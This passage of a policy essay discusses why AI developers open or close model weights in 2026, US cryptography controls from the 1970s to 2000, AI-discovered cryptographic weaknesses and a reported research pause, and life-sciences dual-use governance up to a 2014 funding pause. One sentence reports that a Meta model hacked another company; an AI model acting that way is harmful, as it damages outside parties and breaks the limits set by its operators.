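On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, though Zuckerberg promised open models later in the same family (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, afterwards told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology, according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. In its safety report, Meta (2026) judged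 that its protections had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in its assistant, Meta AI. Both statements can be true, because protections on Meta's servers do not cover downloaded copies.

Meta was not leading the field. Its Muse Spark model scored 52 on a combined index of ten benchmarks, behind two models at 57 and one at 53, according to *Life After Llama*, and it was weaker at coding. But Meta had begun offering an API preview to selected partners, so it was starting to build a business that open weights could undercut, which it did not have in 2024.

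Four months later, on 10 August 2026, Meta became more open again when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models small enough to run on a laptop and trained to imitate Muse Spark. It also promised to release the weights of a later model, Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg published an essay that warned against letting a few companies control AI and called for stronger American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta might also be trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic.

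Zuckerberg's essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). This timing suggests that Meta does not simply close its models when danger rises. But a small model that runs on a laptop may be much less dangerous than the one it imitates. Meta also said that its independent board would approve safety criteria for releases and review whether models met them (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026).

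The larger release came on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) described a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. According to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026), Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's internal risk framework. This is what one would expect if biological risk had kept Muse Spark closed in April and Meta had since reduced that risk.

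By then, though, Meta had a better model to sell. It had just introduced Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, with Wang citing security and performance as reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta therefore had less to lose by giving away Spark at about the same time as it decided that doing so was safe. Outsiders could learn something from the biological test results before and after the extra training, particularly if the tests covered attempts to undo it.

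Zuckerberg's position is less absolute than his essay might suggest. In The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticised laboratories that train advanced models without releasing them. But by release he meant wide access, which a hosted product can also provide, and he acknowledged that Meta does some closed work.

### Chinese developers close some models and open others

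Alibaba and Z.ai had built their reputations on open weights. But in spring 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and Z.ai announced a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo.

ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed the shift to developers' need to make money. Chinese developers had much less investment than American ones, and the government had praised open source without paying for it. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, wrote that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had recently gone public and faced pressure from shareholders. Alibaba wanted to offset its costs, even though its Qwen models accounted for more than half of all downloads of open models worldwide.

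Neither account attributes the closures to danger. Alibaba and Z.ai did not have the world's best models, so closing can evidently be attractive to a developer that doesn't lead the world, provided it has customers who will pay. ChinaTalk notes that Chinese firms face somewhat less direct competition from Western models at home, which would make such customers easier to find.

Not every strong Chinese model was closed. In the summer Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released the open-weight Kimi K3, and Z.ai later released the weights of GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Kimi K3 rivalled the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. Only about ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Kimi K3 showed how quickly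 a model near the frontier could become available to everyone, though it did not prove Amodei wrong, because general benchmarks do not measure those abilities.

Neither explanation easily accounts for Moonshot's decision to release the weights of Kimi K3. Models were becoming more dangerous, and the company presumably could have charged for exclusive access to such a good one. Moonshot may have released it because openness had become a way to win customers. The five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that such models could cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

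This also complicates Jamison and Yu's suggestion that openness matters less for strong models because few people can afford to run them. A marketplace removes much of that obstacle, because a developer can pay someone else to run the weights. Moonshot may not get the money, since other companies can host the same model.

Companies outside China have kept releasing weights too. The Next Web reported that the French developer Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 model in late October 2026. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it pitched as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon earns a great deal by renting out the computers on which people run models like Ergo.

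### Would open developers stop if closing paid?

In *Open Weight Durability*, AI researcher James Betker argues that open-weight models are expensive to train and almost certainly don't pay for themselves. He attributes their survival to heavy investment in AI, the prestige of open work, light regulation, and the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic hold over everyone else. He doubts that a Chinese laboratory would release its weights if it overtook those two companies. He gives Meta as an example of a company that promoted openness when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead.

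Betker believes that the leaders of open laboratories sincerely support open weights, but suspects that they would release less if closing became valuable enough. Granting their sincerity makes his claim more plausible, because people can honestly hold a principle and still give it up when they have enough to gain.

The Chinese closures support him more strongly than his own example does. Meta ranked fourth when it closed Muse Spark, and Wang gave a specific safety reason, whereas Alibaba and Z.ai closed models under obvious pressure to earn money. Kimi K3 counts somewhat against him, but his prediction about a Chinese leader has not been properly tested, because Kimi K3 rivalled the American models without clearly beating them.

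Developers who cite safety can reply that Betker leaves out the cases in which they gave something up. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 when it had nothing to sell, and it limited what GPT-3's paying customers could build. Such sacrifices are better evidence of concern about harm than a public statement. Closing Muse Spark is weaker evidence, because Meta could still offer the model in its own apps and sell access later. It gave up some goodwill among developers but little obvious revenue.

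Developers who cite principle have a harder time justifying closed models. Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power is serious, even though it also suits a company that is behind. But the argument applies most strongly to the best models, and Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed. Wang's appeal to security may justify that exception. If so, Meta's principle is to be open until a model becomes too dangerous, and what it releases depends on who decides when that happens.

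Nobody outside these companies can settle how much each motive mattered. Most of the stated reasons come from executives and company announcements, and most of the evidence of danger comes from tests that the developers ran themselves. A company may also have several reasons that would each have been enough, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and then even a frank executive might not know which one was decisive. Commercial position seems to explain more of the changes since 2020 than measured danger does, though Muse Spark could be an exception. A field should therefore not treat a leading developer's decision to close its weights as evidence that the technology has become dangerous, or continued openness as evidence that it is safe.

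As a remedy, Betker wants companies that profit from something other than the model to build open-weight models, as the chip maker NVIDIA already does. He thinks robot manufacturers should do the same because it would help them sell hardware. He has good reasons for this, including that people should not have to rely on a distant company to control a machine in their home. But a manufacturer that earns its money from robot arms would have little commercial reason to close its models, however capable they became. If one of them were dangerous, somebody would have to decide to withhold it for that reason alone.

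## Why did controls on cryptography loosen as the field matured?

Cryptographers design codes that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. They had less freedom than developers of language models, who have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish. From the 1970s, the US government tried to limit what cryptographers could publish and sell. It dropped most of those limits between 1996 and 2000, just as encryption was becoming a large business.

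Cryptographers design ciphers, which scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. They also look for attacks, which are ways to read the message without being given the key. Twentieth-century US controls mainly restricted ciphers. The dispute that became public in December 2026 is about attacks, so good reasons for releasing ciphers may not apply to it.

### What public research threatened in the 1970s

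In the early 1970s most American experts on codes worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Until then they would have needed to exchange a key beforehand, perhaps by courier, which was practical for an embassy but not for millions of strangers doing business by computer.

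The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but according to an internal history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, it "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified". Hellman told Communications of the ACM that the agency was upset because it thought it had a monopoly on the subject and could control what people published.

The agency had reason to worry, since every foreign government that adopted a good public cipher would become harder to spy on. Banks, companies and private computer users stood to gain because they had little protection of their own. In his Stanford Magazine article, Corrigan-Gibbs judges that both sides' concerns proved prescient.

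The NSA was also poorly placed to weigh these interests. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from IBM, for its unclassified data, and banks soon used it too. The NSA had pressed IBM for a shorter key, and they settled on 56 bits. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find such a key in about a day. The NSA was one of the few organisations that could have afforded one in 1977.

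Secrecy had also failed to stop others from discovering the central idea independently. Three mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had worked out much the same methods between 1970 and 1974, but GCHQ did not disclose this until 1997. Its secrecy kept the idea from the public for only a few years, during which no bank or company could use it.

### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

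In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper, to warn that IEEE journals and a coming symposium might break the rules on arms exports. Those rules classed encryption equipment as a munition and also covered technical data about it. A talk given inside the United States could count as an export because a foreigner in the audience could carry the data home. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) confirms that officials had used the restriction on technical data to limit academic research at open scientific meetings.

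Meyer worked for the NSA, which said he had written on his own initiative. The IEEE replied that authors were responsible for getting any clearance they needed. Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman was within the law, but pointed out that Hellman himself could go to prison if a court disagreed. At the symposium that October, Hellman presented the work of two of his students himself, because a prosecution would have harmed them more so early in their careers. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules against academic publication in this way was unconstitutional, but the rules did not change.

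The government could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials forbid an inventor to disclose a patent application. In the spring of 1978 it used the act against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and against a Seattle group led by Carl Nicolai that had built a cheap voice scrambler. They risked two years in prison if they disclosed their inventions. Davida and Nicolai went to the press, Davida's university protested, and the government lifted both orders within months. The cases drew far more attention to the inventions than the patents would have, and they also worried Congress. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a December 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, covered public cryptography together with invention secrecy and the secrecy of atomic energy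 data.

### Voluntary review before publication

Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977 to 1981, first wanted a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. An NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014), described the bill as "dead on arrival". Hellman later recalled arguing that such a law would have achieved little because angry academics would give a hundred talks before submitting a paper, so the agency needed researchers who wanted to help it.

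The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In the summer of 1980, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA cipher. The NSA had decided that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men ask the agency itself for funding. The New York Times put the story on its front page. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the episode with the controls that physicists had faced at Los Alamos and biologists in 1976, and observed that mathematicians had so far escaped similar controls.

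A compromise followed in February 1981, when a study group convened by the American Council on Education, with members from universities, learned societies and the NSA, recommended a trial of voluntary review. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA before publishing it. If the agency saw a danger, it would explain its objection as far as secrecy allowed and ask for changes or a delay. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from names supplied by the council. The author would remain free to publish. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint was unnecessary and would discourage research.

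The agency seems to have received at most a few hundred papers during the 1980s, and it asked for changes to only a handful. Perhaps the research was harmless, or perhaps authors with alarming results did not send them to the agency. The field was also growing and spreading abroad, with annual conferences in Europe as well as California. The scheme faded because an American author gained little from waiting while a colleague in Israel or Belgium published.

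The limits of informal pressure became clear in 1989. Xerox held back a paper on fast software ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on an internet newsgroup. Voluntary review did give the NSA early notice of some results with little burden on authors. But it depended on cryptographers being a small community whose members knew one another, which was no longer true by the end of the decade.

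### Short keys and what they cost

The export rules lasted longer because they applied to products. A company could sell strong encryption inside the United States but needed a licence to sell it abroad. In 1992 the government agreed to approve mass-market software quickly if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. The table shows how long trying every key would take at about 90 billion keys a second, the speed a purpose-built machine reached in 1998.

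| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | about $10^{20}$ years |

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took up a public challenge to read a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. He used about 120 workstations and a couple of larger computers that were otherwise idle, and found the 40-bit key in eight days. A few months later seven prominent cryptographers and engineers, including Diffie and Rivest, estimated that a $400 chip could recover such a key in about five hours. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for new systems, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for twenty years.

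The 56-bit keys of DES lasted a little longer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000, about an eightieth of the price Diffie and Hellman had estimated in 1977.

The rules hurt Americans as well. Selling one weak version everywhere was simpler than maintaining two, so many people in the United States used export-grade software even though the law allowed them stronger encryption. The weak options also stayed in use long after the rules had gone, which suggests that a deliberately weakened standard, like an open release, is hard to undo. In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw caused by export-grade encryption left in web software. More than a third of the secure websites with certificates that browsers trust were vulnerable. Logjam, a second flaw with the same origin, followed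 in May and affected about 8% of the million most popular sites.

### PGP, Bernstein and the reforms

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, gave away an encryption program called PGP in 1991. It soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in January 1996 without charges. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, since the export rules did not cover printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version of the code and turned it back into a working program. Officials had already treated print and software differently in 1994, when they allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but refused a licence for a floppy disk holding the code printed in it.

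Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls in court in 1995. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written a cipher and wanted to publish it with a paper about it, but the State Department had told him that he needed an arms export licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is a form of speech, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the new hearing. The case therefore put pressure on the government but produced no final ruling that others could rely on.

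In 1996, a National Research Council committee also supported loosening the controls. Congress had requested the study, and 13 of the committee's 16 members held clearances to see secret evidence. The committee concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and that people could debate the policy properly without classified information. Officials could no longer answer critics by saying that anyone who knew the secrets would agree with the controls. The committee proposed relaxing export controls in steps, beginning with 56-bit DES, rather than abolishing them.

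The government moved in steps too, and faster than the committee had advised.

| Date | What exporters could do |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Get quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits |
| End of 1996 | Deal with the Commerce Department, which took over commercial encryption from the State Department, and export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys |
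| End of 1998 | Export 56-bit products to most countries without that promise, and stronger ones to banks and some other industries |
| January 2000 | Export retail products with keys of any length after one technical review, and post public source code after notifying the government |

### Why growth was a reason to open

In robotics and language models, a developer with more to sell has more reason to keep its work closed. Growth had the opposite effect in cryptography because the controls stopped companies from selling. By the late 1990s banks, online shops and software makers all needed strong encryption and had the money to lobby for it. Few of them wanted to give anything away. RSA Data Security, one of the leading firms, opposed the export rules while charging others to use its patented cipher. So commercial growth explains well why the government let the technology spread, but it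 doesn't explain well why researchers like Bernstein and activists like Zimmermann published code, mostly without expecting to earn from it.

The case for loosening controls depended partly on the fact that ciphers are mainly defensive. A cipher can hide a criminal's messages, which makes police work harder, but it cannot break into anything, and far more people need to protect bank payments and medical records than need to hide crimes. In *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, written for the Commerce Department, Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) had already weighed growing private needs for security against constraints on exports and research. As computers spread, the benefits of making cryptography more widely available kept growing.

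Second, foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. A survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 foreign countries by June 1999, at least 167 of them strong. An American export therefore added less risk than it would have in 1977. Defenders of controls were right that it still added some, because American companies made the browsers and operating systems that most of the world used, and people who would never look for a Finnish encryption program would use whatever came with their computer. The rules could not keep strong ciphers from a determined spy, but they probably delayed the default encryption of ordinary foreign traffic, which was much of what the NSA wanted to read.

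Inman came to think that he had worried about the wrong thing. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes him as saying he would rather have asked how quickly the researchers could make their systems available. However, the outcome may look better than it was. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, that worked, among other things, to make commercial encryption easier for the agency to defeat. The government may have found it easier to give up public controls because it had secret alternatives.

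Anyone applying this history to another field has to check again whether the technology is mainly defensive and whether foreign equivalents exist. Robot models and tools for finding software flaws aren't mainly defensive, and the newest systems may have no foreign equivalent.

### Releasing an attack

Cryptographers publish attacks as well as ciphers. Nobody can prove that most ciphers are secure, so people trust a cipher because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If those attempts were secret, users could not tell a strong cipher from one that nobody had examined.

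But an attack on a cipher already in use helps thieves and spies until everyone has replaced the cipher, and anyone who recorded old messages can still read them afterwards. The harm depends on how practical the attack is and how soon users can switch. The 1998 DES-cracking machine cost a quarter of a million dollars, and better ciphers were already available, so publishing its design did more to persuade people to abandon DES than to help criminals.

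Withholding an attack has worked at least once. IBM's designers discovered a powerful general attack on ciphers in 1974, made DES resistant to it, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published the attack around 1990. DES users lost nothing by the delay, but designers elsewhere went on making ciphers that the attack could break, such as Japan's FEAL.

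Secrecy is less useful when rivals are close to finding the same attack. Suppose users need $M$ months to replace a cipher and a hostile group would find the attack by itself after $R$ months. Secrecy then protects users for the shorter of $M$ and $R$. For IBM's attack, $R$ was about 16 years, but it could be months when AI systems search for attacks.

### The attacks that AI models found in 2026

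AI companies began by publishing what they found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks that the company's researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another was on a deliberately reduced version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such attacks, because the world was still choosing its next generation of ciphers.

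Those new ciphers are called post-quantum because they are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the public-key encryption now in use. Several rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of these problems. It had shown the results to several outside experts two weeks earlier, and they had an assessment ready the day the attack was published.

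CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, says the attack is far slower against the current US standards than older attacks, which are already impractical. Against even the smallest versions, it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The result matters because the number of steps grows much more slowly than experts had expected, at about $n^{O(\log n)}$, where $n$ is the size of each structured part of the lattice. However, the standards fix $n$ at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts. The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It still advised organisations to continue the move to post-quantum ciphers, because quantum computers could break existing ciphers with far fewer resources. NIST (2026), the US standards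 agency, said it remained confident in its standards.

Publishing these results was an easy decision. The attack is impractical, much of the world has not yet installed the ciphers it targets, and other papers in the set strengthened the case for a related family of ciphers that lack the special structure. If lattices have a weakness, users would much rather learn of it before they finish moving to lattice-based ciphers.

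On 2 December, US officials announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption now in use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027.

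The two companies' choices follow a sensible rule. Anthropic published attacks on proposed or impractical targets, and both companies withheld attacks on ciphers people depend on today.

Withholding the details still causes problems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that neither NIST nor the companies have named the affected ciphers, so organisations can't tell what to replace first. The head of the network company Cloudflare advised people to assume the worst about two families of ciphers that protect most of the web, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian fears a rushed and expensive upgrade that takes important systems down. The details can also leak indirectly, and at least one expert has tried to work out what is broken from the list of ciphers that the NSA told its contractors to remove.

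### Whether to pause the research

The government seems to have asked for more than discretion. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that all three did, and the joint statement mentions no pause. VandeHei reports that the companies had told officials they could plausibly break important encryption with enough computing power, and that some in the intelligence agencies feared China would steal the work.

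Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories, and that cryptography became strong through open scrutiny. Her distinction answers most of the usual arguments for a pause, but it doesn't fully answer the fear of theft, because a laboratory that keeps working will have more to steal, whatever it publishes. Better security at the laboratories would address that fear with less disruption than stopping the research.

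How much harm a pause does depends on how far ahead the American companies are. One of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind, and said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. If those estimates hold for cryptography, and a Chinese group uses enough computing power, it could find the same weaknesses before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished replacing their encryption, and well before slower organisations have started. A pause would then leave American defenders knowing less about the next weakness without keeping it from anyone else for long. Neither condition is certain, since a model that does well in general may lag further behind in a specialised field.

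The NSA is reportedly considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at important findings. The first look resembles the 1981 review, except that authors could then ignore the agency's advice. Such control is also more practical now because the work needs models and computing power that only a few American companies have, whereas in 1981 a mathematician could do it with few other resources. Some foreign cryptographers at these companies fear that the government will classify their results and bar them from seeing their own work.

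OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The day before, OpenAI and Anthropic had published a joint statement citing Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements. For now the companies appear to be complying with a request, so there is no licensing rule for anyone to challenge in court as Bernstein did.

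## How have the life sciences decided what to withhold?

Biologists began by restricting themselves, whereas US officials tried to stop cryptographers from publishing. In 1974 they postponed certain experiments but continued to publish the rest of their work. Since then, journals have tried leaving details out of papers, governments have tried refusing to fund some projects, and AI developers have tried leaving some data out of model training. These measures apply at stages from the grant application to the finished paper or model, and those applied later in the process have been harder to carry out.

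### The 1974 moratorium and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They called the result recombinant DNA. Some worried that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape a laboratory and spread among people, and nobody knew how likely that was.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but researchers appear to have followed it. The letter also called for an international meeting to decide what should happen next.

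The meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, drew about 140 people, mostly scientists, with some lawyers, journalists and officials. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. A few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. They expected some of their estimates to be wrong and wanted the rules revised as evidence came in.

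The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in June 1976. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, the next year concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* bacteria was very unlikely to start an epidemic, even if it carried foreign genes. Animal tests reported in 1979 supported that conclusion. NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed no more than local oversight.

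While the rules lasted, they hindered some research and did not cover all of it. In 1978 a Harvard group had to take its work on insulin genes to a secure government laboratory in England. The start-up Genentech built its insulin gene chemically, which the NIH rules did not cover, and produced human insulin first. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the voluntary moratorium was a mistake. It delayed harmless work, but nobody could have known in 1974 that the work was harmless, and the moratorium lasted only about seven months.

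Other fields may find the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research hard to copy. Few laboratories could do the work then, hardly anyone earned money from it, and scientists could safely test whether the main worry was justified. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda and focused on accidents, so they did not have to decide whether a published result might help an attacker.

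NIH's rules have stayed in place long after the fears behind them faded. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old rules with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work.

### The Fink report's seven classes

Concern about deliberate misuse grew after someone mailed anthrax spores to US politicians and journalists in 2001. That same year, an Australian team reported that it had accidentally made a mouse virus more lethal. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven classes of experiment that should be reviewed before they begin. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025), Gillum, Knight and Vogel treat this report as the foundation of later US policy on dual-use biology.

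The seven classes are triggers defined by subject, so a project needs a review because of what it might produce, regardless of how young the field is or whether anyone earns money from it. The policy that the United States Government (2026) issued 22 years later still takes this approach and lists seven outcomes of its own.

| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make a vaccine ineffective | Disrupt immunity or a vaccine |
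| Make a pathogen resist useful drugs | Make an agent resist prevention or treatment, or evade detection |
| Make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Make an agent more harmful |
| Make a pathogen spread more easily | Make an agent more stable or easier to spread |
| Change which species a pathogen infects | Change which species or tissues an agent infects |
| Help a pathogen evade detection | Covered with resistance to treatment |
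| Turn an agent or toxin into a weapon | No separate entry |
| No separate entry | Make people, animals or plants more susceptible |
| No separate entry | Recreate an eradicated or extinct agent |

The consequences of being on the list have changed more than the list itself. Fink's committee wanted scientists to discuss projects on it with local review committees, and expected many of those projects to go ahead. The 2026 policy denies federal funding to research that meets its definition.

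Triggers of this kind are practical because a reviewer can apply them to a proposal before there is any result to withhold. But they do not measure marginal risk, so an experiment that repeats well-known work can fall into the same class as one that discovers something new.

The report also led to the creation of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that people could misuse. In 2007 the board proposed a general system for reviewing such research. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the proposal had still not received an official response in late 2011. So although the field had agreed on which research was concerning, it had not made anyone responsible for checking for it.

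### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, though some scientists thought the true rate was lower because mild cases went uncounted. It did not spread from person to person. In autumn 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both groups had produced modified viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans.

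NIH had paid for both studies. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research on dual-use grounds after scientists had submitted them. US officials asked the NSABB for advice, but it had no power to block publication.

In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It wanted the journals to publish the main finding, that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, because health officials needed to know it. But it wanted them to leave out the details needed to repeat the work, because it thought the possible harm from those details was greater than their benefit to science and public health.

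In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They defended their research but said that governments and scientists needed time to discuss it. In February Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter after the meeting calling for full publication. The two groups also revised their papers after the meeting.

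The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the revised versions. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New information from the field suggested that knowing the mutations might help officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that if the United States held back useful health information, other countries would be less willing to cooperate against pandemics.

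The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, since his viruses seemed about as dangerous as the natural strain. They doubted that the benefits would arrive soon, because natural viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones and the world's monitoring systems were not good enough to catch a fast-spreading strain before it escaped. They thought that focusing too much on the laboratory mutations could even distract people from more important ones.

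Another reason was practical. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that officials "couldn't make redaction work". No good international system existed for sending the missing details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, later complained in a letter that officials had designed the agenda to produce a vote for publication.

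The split vote suggests that the board did consider what was in the papers, since six members objected only to Fouchier's, even though the trouble with redaction applied equally to both. But that trouble ruled out the board's first choice. There was no way to give a vetted laboratory in Indonesia the full methods while giving the public only a summary, so the board had to choose between publishing and suppressing. Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a way to give sensitive results to people with a legitimate use for them, but nobody had built this kind of gated access in advance.

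*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his final manuscript abroad, much as the US government had once treated cryptographers' papers. He applied under protest and received the licence.

### From a funding pause to a funding ban

After the H5N1 dispute, the US government moved its main controls from publication to funding. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) follows these policies up to 2024, and the table continues to July 2026. "Gain-of-function" research, a term that appears throughout the debate, gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is routine and harmless, which has caused much confusion.

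| Date | What the US government did | Research affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Required funders to review risks | Work on 15 listed agents that might have any of seven effects |
| February 2013 | Set seven conditions for funding | Work that might let H5N1 spread through the air among mammals |
| October 2014 | Paused funding | Work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals |
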